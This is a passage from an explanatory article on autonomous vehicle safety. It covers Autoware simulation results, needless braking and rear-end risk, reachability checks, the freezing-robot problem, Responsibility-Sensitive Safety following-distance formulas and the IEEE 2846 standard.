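Only a collision counts as a failure, so an overcautious system can pass. When another car cut in, Autoware braked at an average of about 2 metres per second squared in every run, although the deceleration needed ranged from 0.1 to 4.9. It braked harder than necessary in at least 67 of 108 runs and passed. It also passed the car-following test, where it stayed at least 5.5 seconds behind the other car at a steady speed, although the researchers considered 0.9 to 2.2 seconds normal.

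They did record this behaviour, grading each run on a scale from aggressive to ultra-conservative. Liu, Wang and colleagues' companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), warns that braking harder or earlier than other drivers expect may cause rear-end crashes. But a poor grade for overcaution does not affect whether the system passes.

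The scenarios also usually have no vehicle behind the automated car. An exception arose by accident in two of the 74 cases, both in a roundabout, when Autoware passed the merging point ahead of another simulated car and then braked. It slowed from more than 4 metres per second to about 0.5 within roughly two seconds. The other car, travelling at only about 2 metres per second (4 to 5 mph), hit it from behind in all six runs. An attentive human driver would probably have stopped, so these runs show that Autoware could brake at a bad moment, but not how often people would hit it as a result.

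A second test used whole trips through simulated traffic, where unplanned situations could develop. The simulated drivers sometimes overlooked a nearby vehicle, as real drivers do. Serious mistakes are rare, so the researchers made them more common and gave the resulting crashes less weight. If a dangerous cut-in normally happens once in 10,000 opportunities but the simulation produces it once in 10, each crash it causes counts as a thousandth of a crash.

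After about 3,500 laps, they estimated that Autoware would crash about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as a human driver. The laps also revealed opposite mistakes in how it treated other drivers:

- It stopped at a green light and blocked traffic because it predicted that a car facing a red light would drive through. Its prediction software did not take traffic lights into account.
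- In a roundabout, where it had priority, it did not slow for an aggressive driver until that driver was already in its path.

Autoware predicted worse driving than it should have in the first case and better driving than it should have in the second. The test also revealed a fault that left Autoware stuck in a small roundabout after it tried to avoid another car. The developers fixed it after the researchers reported it.

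### The driver behind

None of these tests measures how a real person reacts when an automated vehicle ahead brakes. That reaction depends heavily on whether the person expects the braking. To judge Autoware's reactions, Liu and colleagues used benchmarks from earlier research on human drivers, who take about 0.7 seconds to brake when they expect to and about 1.5 seconds when something surprises them.

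The difference is large enough to determine whether there is a crash. Suppose again that two cars are travelling at 15 metres per second and the driver behind can brake at 6 metres per second squared.

| What the first car does | Gap needed if the driver behind expects it | Gap needed if it is a surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes to a stop at 3 m/s² | 1.5 m | 6.8 m |
| Brakes to a stop at 7 m/s² | 13.2 m | 25.2 m |

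With a gap of 15 metres, a driver who expects the harder stop avoids a collision and a surprised driver does not.

Turning on the brake lights earlier could help the driver behind. If they came on 0.8 seconds before the hard braking, a surprised driver would need no more room than one who had expected the stop. But if the robotaxi waited that long to brake hard for a real hazard, it would travel up to 12 metres further before doing so. It would be better to turn on the lights while the software is still determining whether to brake hard, although drivers might learn to ignore them if they came on too often.

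A driving simulator is a good way to study these effects safely. Volunteers could follow a simulated robotaxi while researchers changed one thing at a time: how abruptly it braked, when its brake lights came on, or whether a label identified it as automated. Drivers might leave more room for a labeled car, or they might be more likely to overtake it. Volunteers' reactions to the first unexplained stop are probably the best guide to how they would react on a road, because in repeated trials they will come to expect more stops.

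Computer simulation can cover far more combinations of speed and distance than tests with volunteers can. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) used Chinese crash records to create 60,480 versions of a rear-end scenario, varying the two cars' speeds, the distance between them and how quickly the front car slowed.

However, Zhou put the automated car, which ran Baidu's Apollo software, behind the other car, whereas in real rear-end collisions the automated vehicle is usually in front. The front car in Zhou's scenarios also slowed at an average of no more than 1.85 metres per second squared, far short of an emergency stop. Reversing the positions would require a realistic model of a surprised human driver, and the results would be only as accurate as that model.

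### Passing both kinds of test

Controlled tests can separate causes that are mixed together in road data. The Autoware tests did this by ruling out poor sensing and repeating each case. A crash on a public road happens only once, so investigators have to infer what would have happened if the vehicle had behaved differently.

But a vehicle could pass both the false-braking tests and the tests with pedestrians and still misjudge people. The steel plate doesn't move, nor do the parked cars in the pass-through test, and the pedestrians in the response tests always cross. To pass, the vehicle has to recognise objects and respond to movement that has already begun, but it never has to decide whether someone standing at the kerb is about to step out.

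Road users also react to the vehicle, whereas a dummy on a test track follows a programmed path. A pedestrian may wait if the car keeps its speed or start to cross if it slows. The Las Vegas crash depended on what both the motorcyclist and the Zoox vehicle did.

A more demanding test would use two pedestrians who approach the kerb in exactly the same way before one stops and the other steps out. If the vehicle brakes hard before their movements differ, it brakes needlessly for the first, but if it waits until they differ, it may brake too late for the second. It could slow a little for both, but the right amount depends on how likely people are to step out, which the test cannot determine.

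## Formal models: how assumptions about other road users set the braking

A vehicle approaching someone at the kerb has to choose a speed before that person moves. Formal models turn an assumption about what the person might do into a distance or speed that software can check many times a second. In general, the more kinds of behaviour a model allows for, the earlier and more often the vehicle has to brake.

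### Checking every position another car could reach

Under worst-case reachability, a vehicle follows a plan only if no other road user could get in its way. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, designed a method for checking this while the vehicle is driving, and tested it on a Cadillac at Carnegie Mellon University. It works roughly as follows:

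1. The planner proposes a path for the next few seconds, ending with a stop in a safe place.
2. For each short interval of time, the software calculates every position that each other road user could occupy. It allows for sensor error and for any acceleration, braking or steering within set limits.
3. It does the same for the vehicle itself, because wind or a rough road may push it off its planned path.
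4. It tests whether the vehicle's possible positions overlap with anyone else's in any interval. If they never do, the vehicle adopts the plan.
5. If they do overlap, the vehicle stays on the last plan that passed. If no new plan passes in time, it carries out the stop at the end of the old one.

The vehicle therefore always has a stop in reserve that it has already checked. But it may have to use that stop when nothing has gone wrong, because it could not find a new plan that passed the check. The driver behind would see it brake for no visible reason.

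This becomes more likely the further ahead the software looks. In the examples in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff assume other vehicles can accelerate at up to 8 metres per second squared. If a car can do this in any direction, after t seconds it could be up to ½ × 8 × t² metres from where it would have been at a steady speed. That is 4 metres after one second, 16 after two and 36 after three. A traffic lane is about 3.5 metres wide, so within a second any car in the next lane could be in the automated vehicle's lane. Pek and colleagues warn that over a long period the sets can grow until they block the whole drivable area.

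Planning for gentler braking makes the software more cautious, because it has to predict other road users' movements for as long as the vehicle needs to stop, as *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) explains. From 13 metres per second (about 30 mph), a vehicle braking at 8 metres per second squared stops in 1.6 seconds, during which another car could stray 11 metres from its expected position. At 4 metres per second squared, stopping takes twice as long and the other car could stray 42 metres. The paper uses this lower rate as a compromise between comfort and excessive caution.

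### Traffic rules as limits

Practical versions of reachability analysis assume that other people obey certain traffic rules, so they do not cover the full worst case. Althoff and Dolan assume that drivers do not reverse along a lane, exceed a set speed or cross into oncoming traffic, and that pedestrians stay on pavements and crosswalks. If someone breaks one of these rules, the software stops applying that rule to that person. For example, once a pedestrian starts to cross away from a crosswalk, the software accounts for the possibility that the pedestrian will keep going.

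This approach might have helped in Tempe. Uber's software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would follow that lane. Althoff and Dolan's rules let vehicles change lanes when both lanes run in the same direction. The set of possible positions would therefore have included the SUV's lane even while the software misclassified Herzberg as a vehicle, and the SUV would probably have slowed down. But it would also have slowed down for many slow vehicles that stayed in the next lane.

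If a vehicle assumes that people will follow a rule until they break it, it has no protection against the first violation. A person standing at the kerb has not broken any rule, so the vehicle plans as if that person will stay there. Any safety guarantee has the same limit. *SanDRA* (2025), which uses reachability to check the driving decisions of a large language model, guarantees that the vehicle will avoid collisions only if other road users follow the assumed traffic rules.

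Engineers can also reduce needless braking by checking less of the plan. Pek and colleagues check only the first part of the intended path and a short emergency manoeuvre that branches off it. The rest of the path can use an ordinary prediction, such as other cars keeping their speed, because new measurements have usually ruled out most dangerous possibilities by the time the vehicle reaches that part. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) applies a similar idea to hidden road users. The vehicle can follow a "hopeful" plan as long as it also has a fallback that is safe against every position others could reach within the traffic rules.

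These methods define safety as not causing a collision, which leaves out much of the harm from overcautious driving. Althoff and Dolan note that a car in a traffic jam cannot prevent someone from hitting it from behind, so they do not count such a crash against it. *Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments* (2019) treats a robot that completes its emergency stop and stays stopped as not at fault for all time. Under that definition, a robotaxi that stops this way and blocks a junction for an hour is not at fault. Althoff and Dolan's requirement that the vehicle stop in a safe location is better, but only if the designers count a location as unsafe when stopping there would block a fire engine.

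### Why cautious robots freeze

A similar problem affects robots moving through crowds. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the "freezing robot" problem, in which a robot's planner classifies every way forward as unsafe once the environment is complex enough. The robot then stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres, although it usually has a path it could take.

Trautman and Krause argued that uncertain prediction had little to do with the problem, although better prediction would shrink the area that each person might occupy. People in a crowd make room for each other, so a gap that looks closed may open when someone moves towards it. A robot that predicts everyone's path without considering its own effect on them will not expect this. According to *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018), even perfect knowledge of each person's path would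 not solve the problem if the robot has no model of how people cooperate with it.

Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested different planners on a robot in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. The robot completed 488 six-metre runs through the crowd. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best planner that allowed for it. The cooperative planner did about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control, even with nearly one person per square metre.

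The result suggests that ignoring cooperation can make a robot less safe as well as slower, but it is weaker evidence about cars. The researchers attempted about 800 runs to get their 488, and an operator who stayed within a few metres of the robot probably affected how people behaved. A slow robot that wrongly predicts someone will step aside may bump into them, but a car making the same mistake at 30 mph could kill them.

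In *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch*, Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024) extended the idea to milder behaviour, such as an automated vehicle creeping across an intersection. In their example, a robot and a pedestrian approach a door from opposite sides, with room for both to pass. If the robot expects the pedestrian to make no room, it dodges needlessly. If it assumes that the pedestrian's willingness to make room never changes, it may wrongly expect the pedestrian to rush through first, and plan an equally aggressive move itself. Sun and colleagues argue that the robot has to predict how this willingness changes as the two get closer. They illustrated this with a calculation, not a test with people.

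Expecting other road users to cooperate is also an assumption about them, and an optimistic one. A robotaxi can join a busy road more easily if it assumes that the next driver will slow down, but it then depends on that driver noticing it.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, pointed out that a car surrounded by others on a highway cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it, so only a parked car is absolutely safe. They proposed a model based on reasonable behaviour by other road users instead of worst cases.

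Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is meant to ensure that a vehicle never causes a crash and can compensate for other people's reasonable mistakes. It turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not take the right of way if others have not given it.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

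This approach is appealing because a mathematical theorem guarantees that following the rules avoids collisions (Hasuo, 2022, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*), but the theorem holds only if everyone's behaviour stays within the assumed bounds.

For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance d is:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. The table defines the symbols and gives values for an example.

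| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| v | Speed of the car behind | 20 m/s (45 mph) |
| u | Speed of the car ahead | 20 m/s |
| ρ | Response time of the car behind | 0.5 s |
| a | Most the car behind might accelerate during the response time | 2 m/s² |
| b | Least the car behind will brake afterwards | 4 m/s² |
| B | Most the car ahead might brake | Varies |

The first two terms give the distance the rear car travels before it responds, 10.25 metres. By then it could be travelling at 21 metres per second, and it needs another 55.1 metres to stop. The last term subtracts the distance the front car covers while braking. If the front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it covers 25 metres, so the rear car needs a gap of about 40 metres.

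The bound on the front car's braking makes a large difference. The last column shows how many cars an hour a lane could carry if every car were 5 metres long and kept exactly the minimum distance.

| Hardest braking assumed of the car ahead | Distance needed | Time gap at 20 m/s | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 32 m | 1.6 s | About 1,940 |
| 8 m/s² | 40 m | 2.0 s | About 1,590 |
| Stops instantly | 65 m | 3.3 s | About 1,020 |

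The time gaps in the first two rows are within the 0.9 to 2.2 seconds that the researchers who tested Autoware considered normal. In the last row, the vehicle treats every car ahead as if it were standing still, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues said would prevent a normal flow of traffic. Almost nobody drives that way, though the assumption has some basis, because a car can stop almost instantly if it hits something solid.

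When the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car may still accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared for half a second. It must then brake at 4 metres per second squared or more until the distance is safe again. It can often restore a safe distance by losing a little speed, without making an emergency stop.

### When another car cuts in

A safe following distance can become unsafe when another car moves into the gap. Suppose the automated vehicle is 40 metres behind the car ahead, and a third car, also travelling at 20 metres per second, moves into the middle of the gap. The third car is then only 17.5 metres ahead of the automated vehicle, less than half the required distance.

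If the new car holds its speed, the automated vehicle can restore a safe distance in different ways.

| Braking by the automated vehicle | Time until the distance is safe | Speed by then |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 1.0 s | 16 m/s |
| 1 m/s² | 3.3 s | 16.7 m/s |

In both cases, the automated vehicle needs a gap of less than 23 metres by the end, because it is now slower than the car ahead. Gentle braking is easier on the driver behind but leaves the automated vehicle too close for over three seconds. If the new car brakes hard during those seconds, the automated vehicle may not be able to stop in time.

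RSS gives the main responsibility to the driver who cuts in. That driver's sideways movement created the danger, so the proper response is for that driver to stop moving over. If the driver continues, the automated vehicle must take evasive action, provided this would not cause another crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that the automated vehicle should plan to return to a safe distance, which allows it to brake gently when no collision is imminent.

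A more pessimistic assumption can lead to more braking. A vehicle that keeps 65 metres from the car ahead leaves a much more inviting gap for other drivers. If a car moves into the middle of that gap, the vehicle has to brake at 4 metres per second squared for about 1.5 seconds instead of one second.

### What the car in front owes the car behind

RSS places only a weak duty on the front car in a rear-end collision. While the car behind is too close, the front car must not brake harder than a set limit, B. If B is 8 metres per second squared, a robotaxi that brakes at 7 for a shadow has followed the rule, even if a motorcyclist then hits it from behind.

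Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues kept this duty small because requiring the front car to speed up when someone approached quickly from behind could conflict with its need to brake for a car ahead. The software would then have to consider all nearby vehicles together, which takes much more computing and a different kind of proof.

The RSS paper warns that overly defensive driving would confuse other drivers and block traffic, but it tries to prevent this mainly by keeping the required distances modest. RSS can therefore show at most that someone behind was following too closely, not that the braking in the Cruise and Zoox cases was acceptable.

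### IEEE 2846: what is reasonably foreseeable?

The engineering association IEEE published a standard on these assumptions, IEEE 2846, in April 2022. In a presentation on the draft that January, IEEE (2022) defined behaviour as "reasonably foreseeable" if it is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". Under this definition, designers should consider illegal behaviour if it happens often enough, as jaywalking did on Uber's route.

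The standard sets out common situations and, for each, the kinds of behaviour that need a limit. Behind another car, the limit is on how hard that car might brake. When the automated vehicle also has someone behind it, designers must consider three things about the follower:

- how fast it might accelerate
- the least it will brake
- how long its driver might take to respond

With values for these, the formula for following distance can also be turned round to estimate whether the driver behind could stop in time.

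According to *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024), the standard covers only a minimum set of assumptions about movement and mentions the need for regulators or manufacturers to refine them. It does not cover errors in perception or prediction or guarantee the safety of the whole system, according to the working group's web page, IEEE's *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*. A company could therefore follow the standard and still have a vehicle that brakes for shadows. IEEE (2024) later published recommended practice for choosing and checking the values for these assumptions.

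The 2022 presentation found only two regulatory precedents for such limits. Germany let designers assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared, which would mean a gap of 45 metres in the example above. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping treated any braking by the system above 5 metres per second squared as an emergency manoeuvre.

It is hard to take the limits from recorded traffic. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) used almost three hours of drone video from a German university campus. In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the vehicle in front never braked harder than about 2 metres per second squared.

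If a designer used that figure as B, the formula would give a minimum distance of zero. The formula does not apply here because it assumes that the front car may brake harder than the rear one will, but a full calculation still gives only 1.5 metres at 45 mph, which is too close to be safe. The campus had a speed limit of about 31 mph, and such a small sample could easily miss an event that happens once in several hundred encounters. The hardest braking in a recording is therefore a poor guide to the hardest braking a vehicle should be designed to handle.

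### How sure the vehicle should be before it brakes

RSS and reachability both start from detected objects, but it may be uncertain whether an object is there. The vehicle should then brake when the probability of a real hazard exceeds the threshold derived earlier, C_false / (C_false + C_miss), where C_false is the harm of braking when there is no hazard and C_miss is the extra harm of not braking for a real one.

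A vehicle close behind raises C_false. It also lowers C_miss, because braking for a real pedestrian can cause the same rear-end collision. Suppose, as before, that on an empty road C_false is 1 and C_miss is 99, which puts the threshold at 1 per cent. Suppose also that a hard stop with a vehicle close behind has a 30 per cent chance of causing a rear-end collision.

| Who is behind | Harm of being hit from behind | C_false | C_miss | Threshold |
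|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| A car | 30 | 1 + 9 = 10 | 99 − 9 = 90 | 10% |
| A motorcyclist | 100 | 1 + 30 = 31 | 99 − 30 = 69 | 31% |

The numbers are invented. A high threshold still allows hard braking. If the software calculates that a child is almost certainly ahead, the vehicle should brake hard no matter who is behind it.

### Why it helps to slow down early

The vehicle can usually slow down a little before it has to choose between braking hard and doing nothing, an option the threshold above leaves out. Suppose it is travelling at 15 metres per second and detects something that may be a pedestrian 30 metres ahead. It needs one more second to identify it. The driver of a car following at the same speed takes 1.2 seconds to respond to the brake lights, then brakes at 6 metres per second squared.

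| What the vehicle does | Braking needed if the hazard is real | Gap the driver behind needs if it is real | Gap needed if it is a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits one second, then brakes if necessary | 7.5 m/s² | 21.8 m | None |
| Slows at 2 m/s² for one second, then decides | 2, then 5.3 m/s² | 6.8 m | 1.7 m |
| Brakes at 7 m/s² at once, releasing after one second if it was wrong | 7 m/s² | 20.7 m | 9.0 m |

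Slowing gently is the best compromise here. If the pedestrian is real, the vehicle needs less braking than if it had waited, and the driver behind gets a second's warning. If the pedestrian is not real, the vehicle slows by only 2 metres per second, about 4 mph, and the driver behind needs less than 2 metres to adjust.

The planner can therefore use a low probability threshold for easing off and a much higher one for braking hard. Uber's system instead held back all planned braking while it checked the hazard.

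Slowing early cannot help if a hazard appears only a few metres ahead. A vehicle that slows for every doubtful reading will also seem hesitant and may tempt others to overtake. The planner should stop slowing as soon as the evidence of a hazard weakens.

### Which cases are about other people's behaviour?

The documented cases had several causes, and changing the assumptions about other road users would help with only some of them. In the table, "assumption too weak" means the vehicle allowed for too little bad behaviour by others. A "stop rule" is an instruction to stop or wait in certain circumstances.

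| Case | Cause | Is it about other-agent assumptions? |
|---|---|---|
| Uber in Tempe | Assumption too weak about people crossing, with sensing errors and a rule delaying braking | Partly |
| Cruise braking for people behind | Prediction too pessimistic, or sensing error | Partly |
| Zoox braking for a cyclist and a motorcyclist | Prediction too pessimistic | Yes |
| Zoox and the car creeping out of a driveway | Prediction too pessimistic, and too confident | Yes |
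| Autoware stopping at a green light | Prediction too pessimistic | Yes |
| Tesla phantom braking | Probably sensing error | No |
| Waymo waiting at dark traffic lights | Stop rule | Mostly not |
| Robotaxis held in place by emergency lights | Stop rule, according to the crews | No |

The Ford crashes do not fit these categories well. Ford's cruise control ignored stationary vehicles at high speed because of possible sensing errors, not because Ford expected the vehicles to move. There is too little public evidence to tell how much of the Presidio gridlock came from caution rather than ordinary congestion and flat batteries.

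Changing the assumed limit on how hard other drivers might brake would not have stopped a Tesla from slowing for a shadow or cleared the queue of requests from Waymo's cars during the power cut. Better sensing would help with the shadow, and more staff or a different rule would help with the requests.

The Zoox driveway case shows how a pessimistic prediction differs from worst-case planning. Zoox's software planned only for the other car to keep coming out, whereas a reachability check would also have allowed for that car stopping.

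### Objections to reasonable-behaviour bounds

The mathematical guarantee no longer applies when people break the rules assumed in these models, for example by braking harder than the assumed maximum, B. Suppose an automated vehicle is 32 metres behind a car because the vehicle's designers assumed the car would brake at no more than 6 metres per second squared. If the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the vehicle could hit it at about 8 metres per second, or 18 mph.

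However, this would happen only if the automated vehicle also accelerated during its response time and then braked at just 4 m/s². If it held its speed for half a second and then braked at 6 m/s², it would stop with almost 14 metres to spare. The bounds contain enough slack that violating one does not usually cause a crash. RSS also requires the vehicle to take evasive action when others misbehave. Both points are good defences of RSS in ordinary following, but they are weaker when a pedestrian steps out at close range, because there may be no evasive action left to take.

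Braking ability and road grip vary so much that a fixed bound will be either unsafe or too cautious, according to a 2019 criticism that *VLM-CASE* (2026) summarises. For example, if a wet road cuts the vehicle's own reliable braking from 4 to 3 metres per second squared, while the car ahead can still brake at 8, the safe distance rises from 40 to 59 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accepted that the bounds should differ on wet or icy roads, which answers the objection in principle, but the vehicle still has to recognise how slippery the road is.

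It is harder to decide who should choose the bounds. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) argues in its study of RSS that the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a society accepts. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the bounds, which makes sense because a company gains from shorter gaps and faster trips while other road users bear part of the risk.

Common values would also matter once automated vehicles from different companies follow each other. If one company assumes that nobody brakes harder than 6 metres per second squared and another lets its vehicles brake at 8, the first company's vehicles will leave a gap 8 metres too short when following the second's. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) points out that IEEE 2846 has no procedure for testing whether a vehicle conforms, and does not guarantee that conforming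 vehicles will be safe together. The paper offers a theory of which vehicles such tests should accept.

### Bounds that adapt

Recent work tries to replace fixed bounds with ones that change as the vehicle drives. *SafeCast* (2025), a system for predicting other road users' movements, estimates their acceleration and braking limits from how they have been moving. This is meant to make its predictions more realistic and less conservative. VLM-CASE uses a vision-language model, which can interpret images and text, to adjust safety margins to the surroundings.

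Adapting to observed behaviour could bring back the problem in the campus data. A driver ahead who has braked gently for ten minutes may still brake as hard as possible when a child runs out. If the automated vehicle had moved closer on the assumption that the driver would only brake gently, it would have less room to stop.

In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), experts prove in advance that a controller is safe for any values within certain bounds. The software can then refine those bounds while it is running, but only by methods that the experts have designed to be logically sound. This rules out careless updates, though the result still depends on whether the experts' assumptions match conditions on the road.

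*Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (2026) addresses the cooperation missing from the freezing robot's plans. Its model learns from recorded movements how people share responsibility for avoiding each other, and gives a range of likely splits instead of a single one. A vehicle could use this to estimate how likely a driver is to make room for it. However, the model learns what people usually do, which is not always what they should do. If most drivers give way to someone who pushes in, a vehicle could learn that pushing in works.

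A cautious designer could let a vehicle lengthen its following distance as soon as it detects a driver braking erratically, but require much more evidence before shortening it. Leaving too much room for a while mostly delays the vehicle and lets a few cars cut in, but leaving too little can cause a crash the first time the driver ahead does something unexpected.
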